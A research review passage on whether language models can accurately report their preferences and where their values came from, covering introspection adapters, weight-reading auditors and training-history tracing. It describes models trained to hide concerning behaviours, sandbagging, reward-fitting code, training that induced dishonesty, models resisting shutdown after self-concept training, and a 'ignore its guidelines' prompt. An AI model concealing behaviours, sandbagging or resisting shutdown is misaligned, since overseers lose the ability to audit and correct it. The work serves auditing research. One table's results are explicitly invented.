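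Part of the gain may come from learning how to answer. The example responses contained about as many negative weights as positive ones, so a model that had been reporting only the importance of each attribute could have learned to add a minus sign when a character wanted less of it. But the 50 examples were about other characters, so the model could not have learned from them which attributes needed the minus sign.

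The researchers also tested preferences that nobody had taught the models. They introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal, and estimated the models' weights from 100 choices per character. Practice on the original characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more relevant to moral judgment because a deployed model's moral preferences don't come from training on randomly chosen weights.

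However, models probably have similar ideas about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, so another model might have reported GPT-4o's attribute weights almost as well. A fair test would give a second model the same practice and ask it to predict GPT-4o's weights. The study also doesn't show whether the practice helps with anything other than weighing attributes, and none of the choices it tested were moral.

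### One adapter for many models

Attribute weights are useful only if someone already knows which attributes to ask about. An auditor checking a newly trained model would prefer to ask what has changed and get an answer in plain language. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called diff interpretation tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a secret code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that any version with the adapter attached would name its topic.

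On the 100 remaining topics, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on a different kind of change, in which fine-tuning had taught a model about a news story.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters got 0 out of 100 codes right in each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can name its topic by setting off a version of its own behaviour, whereas naming the code requires working backwards from the behaviour to the input that triggers it. If the same is true of moral preferences, a model might be able to report that it sometimes lies but not when it does so, which is often what a user most needs to know.

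Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and a wider range of behaviours. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one original model, each on examples of a known behaviour. Write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
2. Attach the same new adapter to every copy and ask about unusual behaviour. Adjust only the adapter, so that each copy becomes more likely to give its own description.
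3. Attach the adapter to copies left out of step 2, and have another model score their answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. Use preference training to favour answers that score at least 7 over answers that score at least two points lower. Also favour true descriptions over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the same kinds of question.

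Step 2 minimises the average of

−log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour, A is the adapter, x is the question and yᵢ is the true description. Because M, A and x can be identical for two copies, only Δᵢ can make their answers differ systematically. A correct description of an unfamiliar copy therefore depends on what fine-tuning changed in that copy, unless the adapter has made a lucky guess.

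The full collection had 682 copies in eight categories. Some behaviours have little to do with values, such as mentioning tidal pools in every conversation or always choosing the cheapest home. Others concern how the model treats people, such as downplaying fire risks or encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence. None is a preference about how to judge moral dilemmas, so any conclusion about such preferences has to be inferred.

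### True reports and invented ones

The hardest test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 kinds of concerning behaviour and not to confess it. The behaviours include deferring to users, opposing AI regulation and subtly promoting Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the introspection adapter, the agent's guesses included the right behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor would have had to distinguish it from the incorrect ones.

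Larger models benefited more from adapters. When Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct answers rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Adding categories to the training also helped the 14-billion-weight model with familiar kinds of behaviour, but its rate on AuditBench levelled off at about 10%, so success on familiar kinds of behaviour is a poor guide to success on new ones.

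Memorisation may be part of the problem. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an adapter trained in this way fits its training models almost perfectly within 300 steps, and its performance on AuditBench then declines slightly. They created extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. When three-quarters of the training models were these averaged models, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

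Introspection adapters also invent behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues attached one to the original model, which had none of the implanted behaviours, it often described behaviours from the adapter's training. They also tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. With the adapter, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but so did other misaligned models in 15.8% of answers. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags and an auditor takes one answer from each. At these rates, only about 19% of the models that claimed to sandbag would actually do so:

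(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

Even the true claims were wrong in their details. The models typically said they would answer some kind of question incorrectly unless the user gave a password, which was how sandbagging worked in the adapter's training data.

The adapter's training also affects how readily it reports bad behaviour. Adding a category of harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, to its training reduced the share of correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. Similarly, an adapter trained mostly on good moral preferences might fail to report a bad one.

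The grading is also more lenient than a test of moral self-knowledge should be. One example in the graders' instructions is a model that cares about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Graders are told to mark the model correct if it says it will bring up animal welfare whatever the subject. That report identifies the right value but the wrong behavior, so someone who relied on it would not expect the model to withhold information.

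Another test used a model that researchers had trained to have 52 habits, all of which served the single aim of scoring highly with the model that rates its responses. The model reported two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never mentioned the aim. The adapter's training may explain this omission, since it taught each copy to report only one behaviour. But if a model failed in the same way on moral judgments, a user would learn which verdicts it tends to give but not why it gives them.

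Most of a deployed model's moral preferences would already be present before anyone built an adapter for it. To imitate this situation, Shenoy and colleagues started with two AuditBench models. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other wrote code to fit particular tests and presented it as a real solution. Shenoy's team added other behaviours to copies of each model and trained adapters to report only the additions. When asked about their original behaviours, the starting models described them in 8% and 10% of answers with an adapter and never without one. When the same behaviours were added after the adapter's training, the figures were 22% and 26%. The method can therefore find older tendencies, but much less reliably than newer ones.

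### Can an outsider read the same changes?

Goel and colleagues argue that information about a change in a model's weights is privileged by construction. This information is internal to the model, but an outsider who has the weights has the same evidence. A model's report would count as privileged access, in the sense used so far, only if it contained information that such an outsider can't extract.

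*LoRAcles* describes reader models, which are language models that take the weights of another model's adapter as input and answer questions about what those weights do. The researchers fine-tuned up to 100,000 adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the readers to answer questions about the documents from the adapter weights alone. This method doesn't require anyone to write descriptions of behaviour in advance. The readers set a new record on AuditBench, but they also report behaviours that aren't there and mostly find only the most noticeable changes.

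A control experiment supports the claim that such readers use the weights. The model card for one of them, *LoRAcle*, compares its predictions when given the right weights, random noise or another model's weights. Predictions were best with the right weights and worst with another model's, because the reader then described the wrong model. With noise, it made generic guesses.

*blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) reports that a reader built on Qwen3-14B gave correct answers about AuditBench models 56.0% of the time on average, and was right at least once for 78.6% of the models. These figures are not comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, which came from an agent investigating versions of a larger model. The closest comparison is with Shenoy's adapters on the same Qwen model, where 10% of answers were correct. The outside reader did much better, but the two methods had different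 training and graders, and Shenoy's adapters had not gone through the refinement in step 3.

The outside reader also named the correct trigger at least once in four attempts for 12 of 20 models. Goel's adapters identified none, but the triggers they had to find were random digits, which are probably harder to recover than a meaningful condition such as a request to correct spelling.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes another kind of outside reader, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, including those of fine-tuned models it never saw in training. An agent using one identified the AuditBench behaviours 44% of the time. Specially trained readers may eventually be less necessary. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) cites a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights. The paper itself tests ordinary frontier models on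 networks with as few as 105 weights, whereas an adapter for a large language model has millions.

None of these results shows that a model can report a change that an outsider with access to its weights could not find. Self-report may still be more convenient, because it uses a model that already turns its internal states into language. To show that self-report provides extra information, researchers would have to give an adapter and an outside reader the same training models, descriptions and amount of computation, then test both on the same unfamiliar behaviours.

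### Side effects that nobody chose

All the work described so far used behaviours that someone had deliberately installed, but training can also have effects that developers did not intend. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. If someone had asked that model what the dataset had taught it, "business skills" would have been a true answer but would have left out the dishonesty.

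Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can learn to report such effects. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, made by other people for many purposes. They gave each version and its original 1,523 harmful requests on 13 subjects, including violence, fraud and political persuasion. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The change on a subject c is

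Δe = e(fine-tuned model, c) − e(original model, c),

where e is the average score. A positive value means that fine-tuning made the model riskier. The labels come from measured behaviour, not from what the developers wanted, so some of the changes may have been deliberate.

The researchers then trained adapters to say whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither on a given subject. They used a standard introspection adapter and a new design that processes the original model's output separately from the change that fine-tuning makes to it. They held back some of the models and four of the subjects for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about models the adapters had not seen:

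| Method | Familiar subjects, Qwen | Familiar subjects, Gemma | New subjects, Qwen | New subjects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Ask the fine-tuned model, with no adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
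| New adapter design | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Models without an adapter did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues had made harmful rated themselves fairly accurately without help. But those models had changed drastically and only had to judge how harmful they were overall, whereas Yoshida's models had to judge how they differed from an earlier version on a single subject, and the difference was often small.

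The adapters' advantage also shrinks when they are compared with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On new subjects, the standard adapter did worse than this baseline, while the new design beat the baseline by 8 points for Qwen but by less than a point for Gemma. On a score that weights all three answers equally, the new design reached 26.3 for Gemma and the standard adapter 36.7. The new design's accuracy for Gemma therefore probably came largely from favouring the most common answer.

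The probe is also external to the model, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given its results, self-report has no clear practical advantage in this task. The probe was less accurate than the new adapter on the unseen models in the table, but its average score was higher when the researchers tested new subjects on models it had already seen. Singh and colleagues also found that a simple probe of a model's input can match the model's self-reports.

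The adapters could also write a report of how a model's behaviour had changed, which a probe cannot do because it only chooses among fixed labels. In all six comparisons, these reports were better than those the fine-tuned models wrote without an adapter. However, a language model had written the reference reports by comparing responses from the original and fine-tuned models. An outsider with those responses could therefore write the same kind of report, and the adapter's advantage is that it avoids having to collect them.

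An outsider can sometimes predict a side effect by reading the training data. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. When asked to identify a behaviour that a dataset caused, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time and a frontier model was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-reports would be most valuable for the datasets that both the researchers and the model got wrong. Researchers could train models on those datasets and test whether an adapter reveals the effect.

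Yoshida's study is relevant to values because helping someone commit fraud is a moral failing, but it measures compliance with harmful requests, not moral judgment. A model could become more willing to write a phishing email and still condemn phishing when asked.

### Better answers or a new reading device?

When researchers remove an introspection adapter, the model goes back to reporting almost nothing. A developer can use an adapter to inspect a model, but a user who asks the ordinary assistant why it condemned someone gets the same answer as before. Plunkett's training avoids this problem because it changed the models themselves, so they give better answers without an adapter. But it improved their answers to one kind of question, and an assistant that can rate five attributes from −100 to 100 may still confabulate when it explains a verdict in its own words.

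Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters draw out an ability the model already has, and they cite how little they need to add as evidence. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. One fixed pattern can't store descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the details must come from the fine-tuned model.

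That is good evidence about where the information is, but it does not show that the model was close to having this knowledge of itself. The pattern could instead make the model display its behaviour while it talks, as Goel's explanation for the hidden topics suggests. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a small test of the released adapter, provides some support for this. It used a pattern taken from role-play, without any training in self-report, that makes the model act like a spy. This pattern detected implanted behaviours about as often as the adapter did.

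In one example, researchers trained a copy to structure every explanation as a circular journey. With the spy pattern, it answered a question about itself by describing conversation as a winding path that comes "full circle". A grader who knew about the implanted behaviour could count this as a confession. But the model was also displaying the behaviour it was supposed to report, and an outsider might have spotted the habit in its answer to any question. The test covered only some of the implanted behaviours, and the adapter may still make fewer false reports.

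Researchers could test whether training also improves a model's ordinary explanations of its verdicts on moral dilemmas. They would train the model to report the weights it uses in choosing condos and refrigerators, and run Mayne's prediction test on its moral explanations before and after. If the explanations became better at predicting its verdicts on altered dilemmas, the benefit would have spread to answers the training never covered. If only the reported weights for condos and refrigerators became more accurate, the model would have learned a narrower skill.

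This experiment would need a control group of models that practise on reports with the weights shuffled between characters, to show how much of the benefit comes from learning the format. A closely related model should also get the same practice as the first model and then try to explain the first model's verdicts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes similar controls for a different kind of self-report, including a sham intervention, a probe of the same activations and an observer who sees only the model's visible text.

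The researchers would also have to compare the model's verdicts before and after self-report training, since that training can change behaviour, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Otherwise the explanations might seem to have improved when the verdicts had only shifted to match them.

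## Can a model say which part of its training gave it its values?

A model could correctly report that it puts honesty before kindness and still be wrong about how it came to do so. Researchers can check the report of its priorities against its current choices, but the report of their origin is about training, which ended before the model had any users. Plunkett's models could say roughly how much Macbeth disliked high ceilings, but nobody asked them which training examples had taught them that.

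A model can learn about its training from documents, just as people learn about their own infancy from their families. A woman may know that she was born in Lima and learned her first words from her grandmother only because her family told her, but she still knows it if her family is reliable.

However, many of those documents will be about other models. Much of what a new Claude model reads about Claude in training describes earlier versions, because it was written before the new model existed. In its post announcing the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says that the previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly gives explanations. If a model trained on the new document said that it had learned its values from a list of principles, it would be accurately describing its predecessors rather than itself.

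### Reciting a true account

A developer can fix this by writing documents about the current model and training it on them. Anthropic says the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Claude models use it to produce example responses, rankings, and data that helps Claude "learn and understand the constitution".

The same training therefore teaches the model both how to behave and an account of where that behavior came from. If a Claude model says that its concern for honesty comes from the constitution, it is probably right, at least in part. But it might say the same thing if the data about the constitution had shaped its values and the example responses had not.

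Models can sometimes reveal true facts about their training that the public doesn't know. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. The text was not in the model's instructions, so the model had apparently memorised it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The model's report was grounded, since training on the document enabled the model to reproduce it. But a memorised text shows only that the text was in the training data, not how much it changed the model's verdicts. The model may have learned to make those verdicts from other training data.

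A model's ability to recite the constitution is weaker evidence even that it was trained on the document as a guide to conduct, now that the text is public. The blogger thezvi predicts in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document and discussion of it will spread throughout training data. Another company's model could then quote it at length. Even some Claude models would be wrong to cite it as a full account of their values, because Anthropic says certain specialised models don't fully fit it.

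Citing the constitution would not explain a particular verdict either. The constitution may well have supplied Claude Opus 4.5's principle in the driverless car dilemma, but the model's verdict changed with the victims' genders. A developer is unlikely to have written down a tendency to spare women, so whatever decided the verdict probably came from somewhere else.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a looser connection to training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour the company wants but not every detail of how the company produces it. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read. Much of it summarises other work at the company, and the behaviour it describes is usually no more than about three months ahead of what the models already do. Some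 passages may therefore describe behaviour that existed before anyone wrote them.

The source of a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI says that its Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but that current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A current model could therefore be wrong to say "I show my work because the Model Spec tells me to", even if this could have been true of an earlier model. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons", so its good behaviour could fit the Spec without coming from the principle stated there.

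For the same reason, high compliance with the Spec doesn't show that the Spec caused the behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the tested policies were newer than the older models. If GPT-4o complied with a policy that OpenAI wrote after training it, the text of that policy can't be the reason.

Publication dates can also show that a model is wrong to credit the latest revision for its values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI argues that models "need to understand human intentions and values" to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. A model that finished training before that date could read about the five values in a web search and say its own values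 came from the new document. It would be wrong, though an earlier version of the Spec might have taught it something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the five values, so the revision may have more influence on later models.

### Tracing a statement through training

Researchers with access to the training data and to copies of the model saved during training can study where its values came from without relying on the model's own account. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used both to find out where models' statements about their own consciousness come from. The models were very small by current standards, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. None of the statements were moral, but the same method could be applied to moral judgments.

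Šekrst sets two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence of what it reports. The reference condition is that "I" must refer to the system producing the statement. If a model continues a story in which a chatbot says "I am afraid", the statement fails this condition because "I" refers to a character. The causation condition is that the reported state must help cause the report. Šekrst compares a statement that fails this condition to a recording of someone saying that it is raining, which is not evidence of today's weather.

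The causation condition is close to what grounding requires. A model that says "I trained on a constitution" can meet it through memory, as Opus 4.5 apparently did. "The constitution made me value honesty" is harder to ground, because the document's effect on the model's values would have to influence the report, and memorising the document doesn't ensure that. The reference condition matters too, since a model that says "my training" may be describing the training of an earlier model.

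Šekrst studied two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published copies saved during training. She gave the same forty test items to 66 copies from pretraining and to three from later stages of OLMo 2, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted telltale phrases in four datasets. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which was used to train Pythia. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data. It appears 2,664 times per billion in the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning and 4,907 times per billion in the preference data.

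The behaviour of OLMo 2 changed at the same point:

| Measure | End of pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Responses in which the speaker is an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Direct questions about inner life answered "yes" | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

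When the model answered direct questions during pretraining, it spoke as an AI less than 1% of the time. Nearly all of these answers came from a speaker who was never identified as an AI, so the 30% in the bottom row is not evidence that the pretrained model thought it was conscious.

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the denials in pretraining, because its web text includes conversations with chatbots. But in saved copies of the model, the probability of "feelings" stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose almost 200-fold after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion. A model asked to explain its own denials might well have given the same plausible but wrong explanation.

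The statements also depended on how she asked. The released model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when she simply asked, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When she removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of responses in which the speaker was an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. She concludes that the denials are no better evidence than the claims, because nothing shows that either depends on whether the model is conscious.

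Šekrst concludes only that the causation condition has not been met for these models, which is more careful than saying that their reports are false. She notes that people also learn from others how to talk about feelings, so knowing where a sentence came from doesn't rule out that an inner state contributes to it. For people, though, other evidence shows that their reports depend on their states.

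### From consciousness to values

To use this method on values, researchers would have to trace what the model says about a value separately from how it judges cases. Suppose OLMo 2 says that fine-tuning taught it not to cause harm actively. Researchers could give every copy saved during training the same dilemmas about action and omission, and measure the probability it assigns to each verdict. This works even for a pretrained model that can't yet hold a conversation. If the copy from the end of pretraining already judges harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, and fine-tuning leaves the gap unchanged, the model probably learned the preference from pretraining text and its explanation from other text.

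Bhatia and colleagues have traced how models' stances change, but they studied political topics such as immigration and did not ask the models where their stances came from. Researchers could reuse their saved copies of the models for the other half of the test. They would ask each copy where its view came from, then tell it that the view came from somewhere else and ask again. If a model simply adopts the suggested origin, its answers are probably not based on any record of its own.

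Knowing which training stage mattered doesn't show which texts did, and counting phrases to find them can mislead. In one part of Šekrst's study, fine-tuning made sentences such as "I feel anxious today" less likely relative to matched sentences about others, such as "You feel anxious today". First-person sentences were also relatively rarer in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. But when she compared individual sentences, the changes in frequency and probability had a correlation of −0.38 across seven cases. It would be positive if the change in frequency explained the change in probability, as it had seemed to. She draws no conclusion from so few cases.

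Moral preferences are even harder to count, because they need not come with a set phrase. Thousands of advice columns could teach a model to favour family over strangers without ever stating that rule. A statistical tool called an influence function looks for the effect of a text instead of its wording. It estimates how the probability of a verdict v would change if training had given slightly more weight to one example z:

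influence(z) = −∇log p(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L(z) is the model's error on the example z, ∇ gives the rate of change with respect to each weight, and H describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights move. A positive result means that counting z more heavily in training would have made the verdict more likely. Large models have far too many weights to calculate H in full, so researchers approximate it. The formula also estimates the effect of small changes to the training data, and removing a whole collection of advice columns is a large change. To confirm its effect, researchers would have to retrain the model without those columns.

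All of this requires the training data and the saved copies, so outsiders can't repeat Šekrst's study on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, though OpenAI and Anthropic could.

### When a self-description changes what it describes

Another difficulty is that telling a model about itself can change it. Lulla and colleagues found that training models on a few dozen personality questionnaire items changed their choices in moral dilemmas. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether statements that express no preference have the same effect.

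Researchers taught five open models, including gpt-oss-120b, one of five answers to what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights, its goal, its preferences, the process currently running and the whole family of models. Each answer came with criteria for when that self continues and when it ends. Each version was trained on 1,200 short exchanges, and a separate AI model checked that none of them stated or implied a preference, intention or value judgment.

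Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who planned to end one of these five things without affecting performance. Models that identified with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. The effect was smaller for models that identified with their family (27 points), preferences (24) or goal (8). In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became less opposed to ending things they did not identify with, so they had not simply become more resistant to change.

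In a second test, the new preferences closely followed the descriptions. Models that identified with their weights approved of their own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical copy would replace them, but in only 18% when an unrelated model would. The original models approved in 47% and 58% of answers, respectively. An identical copy has the same weights, so under this description the model survives the shutdown.

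The training may not have been as neutral as it looks. The fine-tuning data for some models included the statement "You end when this process ends", and human writing is full of characters who don't want to end. The models could have combined the new description with what they already knew about such characters. The description would still be a cause of the preference, but the origin would be hard to report because no exchange in the data contained an instruction to refuse deletion. Even a model that could recall every exchange would find none that looked like the source, and counting phrases wouldn't reveal it either.

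In these multiple-choice scenarios, models stated preferences about their own future, not moral judgments. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. They cite a related experiment by James Chua and colleagues, in which training models to claim consciousness changed their preferences about shutdown, monitoring and autonomy. Neither experiment tested whether telling models a story about where their values came from would have a similar effect, so that remains an inference.

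If training a model on descriptions of itself changes its behavior, a false account of its origins could become partly true. For example, a model might become reluctant to lie during pretraining, and its developer might then fine-tune it on articles saying it learned honesty from a constitution. That fine-tuning might make it more like the honest model the articles describe. The articles would then be one cause of its honesty, even though the constitution never was. Anthropic intends this kind of influence on Claude, since it describes the constitution as a document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is".

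### A proposed test with true and false histories

Researchers could test whether models can tell where their values came from, or only repeat what they have been told, by giving them accounts of their training that are sometimes false. The experiment described below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

The researchers would train many copies of one model to favour relatives of the car's owner in driverless car dilemmas. Half the copies would learn this preference by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and half by preference training on pairs of answers. Every copy would then train on short articles about itself that mention the preference. Within each half, the articles would say that the preference came from example answers for a third of the copies, say that it came from pairs for another third, and leave out its origin for the rest. Each account of the origin would be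 true for some copies and false for others, so the results couldn't depend on one account being better written or more plausible.

In new conversations, the researchers would ask each copy which kind of training gave it the preference. The table shows how often the copies might answer "example answers":

| Real origin | Articles credit example answers | Articles credit pairs | Articles give no origin |
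|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Pairs | 85% | 5% | 50% |

If the models only recited, their answers would follow the articles and the two rows would be the same. If they had complete access to the real origin and relied on it, the top row would be 100% throughout and the bottom row 0%. In these invented results, changing the article moves the answers by 70 points in the top row and 80 in the bottom, an average of 75. Changing the real origin moves them by 10, 20 and 10 points, an average of about 13. Results like these would suggest that the models were mostly reciting, with some sign of access to the real origin.

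Copies that had read true articles would name the right origin 95% of the time. Copies that had read false ones would be right only 20% of the time, and copies that had read nothing about the origin would be right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Testing only models that had read true articles would make their self-knowledge look excellent, and anyone who asks Claude about its constitution is running roughly that test.

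Even the 13 points would need checking, because preference training might produce a stronger preference than fine-tuning does, and a model could then guess its history from the strength of its own verdicts. The researchers should therefore compare copies with equally strong preferences, and test whether a second model can guess the origin from the first model's verdicts. If the second model does as well as the first, the result would not show privileged access.

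A finding that the models have no access to the origins of their values would be equally hard to interpret if the two kinds of training left no distinguishable trace. Before adding the articles, the researchers could train a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart using their weights. If the classifier succeeded and the models did not, the information would be in the weights but missing from the models' reports, and an introspection adapter might help the models report it. If the classifier also failed, there might be nothing for the models to report.

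Finally, they would need to measure the copies' verdicts before and after the articles, and give the same articles to copies that had never learned the preference. If those copies also began to favour the owner's relatives, the accurate answer for them would be that they got the preference from reading articles that said they had it.

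## What happens inside the network when a self-report is accurate?

A model that correctly says it learned a preference from example answers may be drawing on some trace of that training or repeating something from an article, and its words could be the same either way. Reports of present preferences raise the same problem. A transcript can't show whether Plunkett's models described Macbeth's preferences about ceilings by drawing on the preference that guided their choices, which would make the report grounded, or on a separately stored fact.

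Singh and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing models with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them, but both might print the same line. Similarly, every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, so an accurate answer doesn't show that the model represents those states as its own. Psychologists face the same ambiguity with people, but anyone who has a model's weights can record and change any number it computes.

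A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to the activations and passes them on. Researchers can test which parts of this process matter in several ways. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model is running. Ablation means switching off part of the network to see what the model can no longer do. Patching means copying activations from one run into another to see which ones account for the difference between the two runs. Patching thousands of parts one at a time is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from how sensitive the output is to each part.

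### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues repeated Plunkett's experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained adapters on the characters' choices, then compared two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training. The model learned most of the preferences well before it could report them accurately. In the earlier copy, the correlation between the random preference weights and those fitted to the model's choices was 0.82, but the correlation between the fitted and reported weights was only 0.25. In the later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

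Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but never learned to report the random preferences when the researchers trained all the models' layers. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with negative correlations, so they tended to report roughly the reverse of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this.

To find where the 32-billion-weight model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed its adapter, which adds weights to each of the 64 layers, from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on. They also worked backwards from the last layer. The later copy's choices and reports responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the other copy's did, so the preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this helped the model report them because the layers run in order. A preference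 that enters the computation near the end may still affect a choice between A and B, but the layers that would put it into words have already run.

The two copies also differ in how much training they had, so this comparison alone doesn't show that location matters. A second experiment controlled the location. The 14-billion-weight model has 40 layers, and when the researchers trained all of them, it couldn't report its preferences accurately. They then froze the later layers and trained only the first 5, 10, 15 and so on. Models with only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers trained gave markedly more accurate reports than models with later layers trained as well, and they still chose well. Having fewer trainable weights did not explain the improvement. So two models could learn the same preferences from the same examples, but only one might be able to report them, depending on which layers the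 training changed.

### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

If one stored preference produces both the choice and the report, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on characters the model had not seen. For each character, they used the same data to train two small adapters, one on top of the earlier copy and one on top of the later copy. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters led to good choices but only the one on the later copy led to accurate reports.

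They then gave every part of each adapter two importance scores, one for choosing and one for reporting. They turned the adapter up gradually from off to fully on and measured how sensitive the model's output was to each part along the way. In simplified form,

importance of part i = aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is what the part adds to the activations when the adapter is fully on, F measures the model's output, and ∂F/∂aᵢ is how fast F changes as aᵢ changes. Writing cᵢ for a part's importance in choosing and rᵢ for its importance in reporting, the similarity between the two tasks is

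similarity = Σcᵢrᵢ / √(Σcᵢ² × Σrᵢ²).

Suppose an adapter had three parts, with importance scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If their scores for reporting were 2, 1 and 0, the similarity would be 0.99. If the reporting scores were 0, 1 and 3, the similarity would be 0.10, because the model would be relying mainly on different parts for the two tasks.

The average was 0.34 for the adapters that gave accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, layer 38 was the most important for both reporting and choosing. In the inaccurate group, layer 38 was the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for choosing. The inaccurate adapters therefore seem to have influenced the choice mainly at a later layer than the one that mattered most for the report.

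Importance scores only estimate cause and effect, so the researchers checked them by switching off parts of each adapter. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and ran the other task. The inaccurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of their full effect.

These results make it less likely that accurate models store the preference they act on separately from the fact they report. If the same stored preference raises both the chance of picking a quiet washing machine and the number the model reports for the importance of noise, changing that preference should change both. To be grounded, a report of a standing preference must depend on the same stored preference as the choices do, but it need not identify what decided a particular choice.

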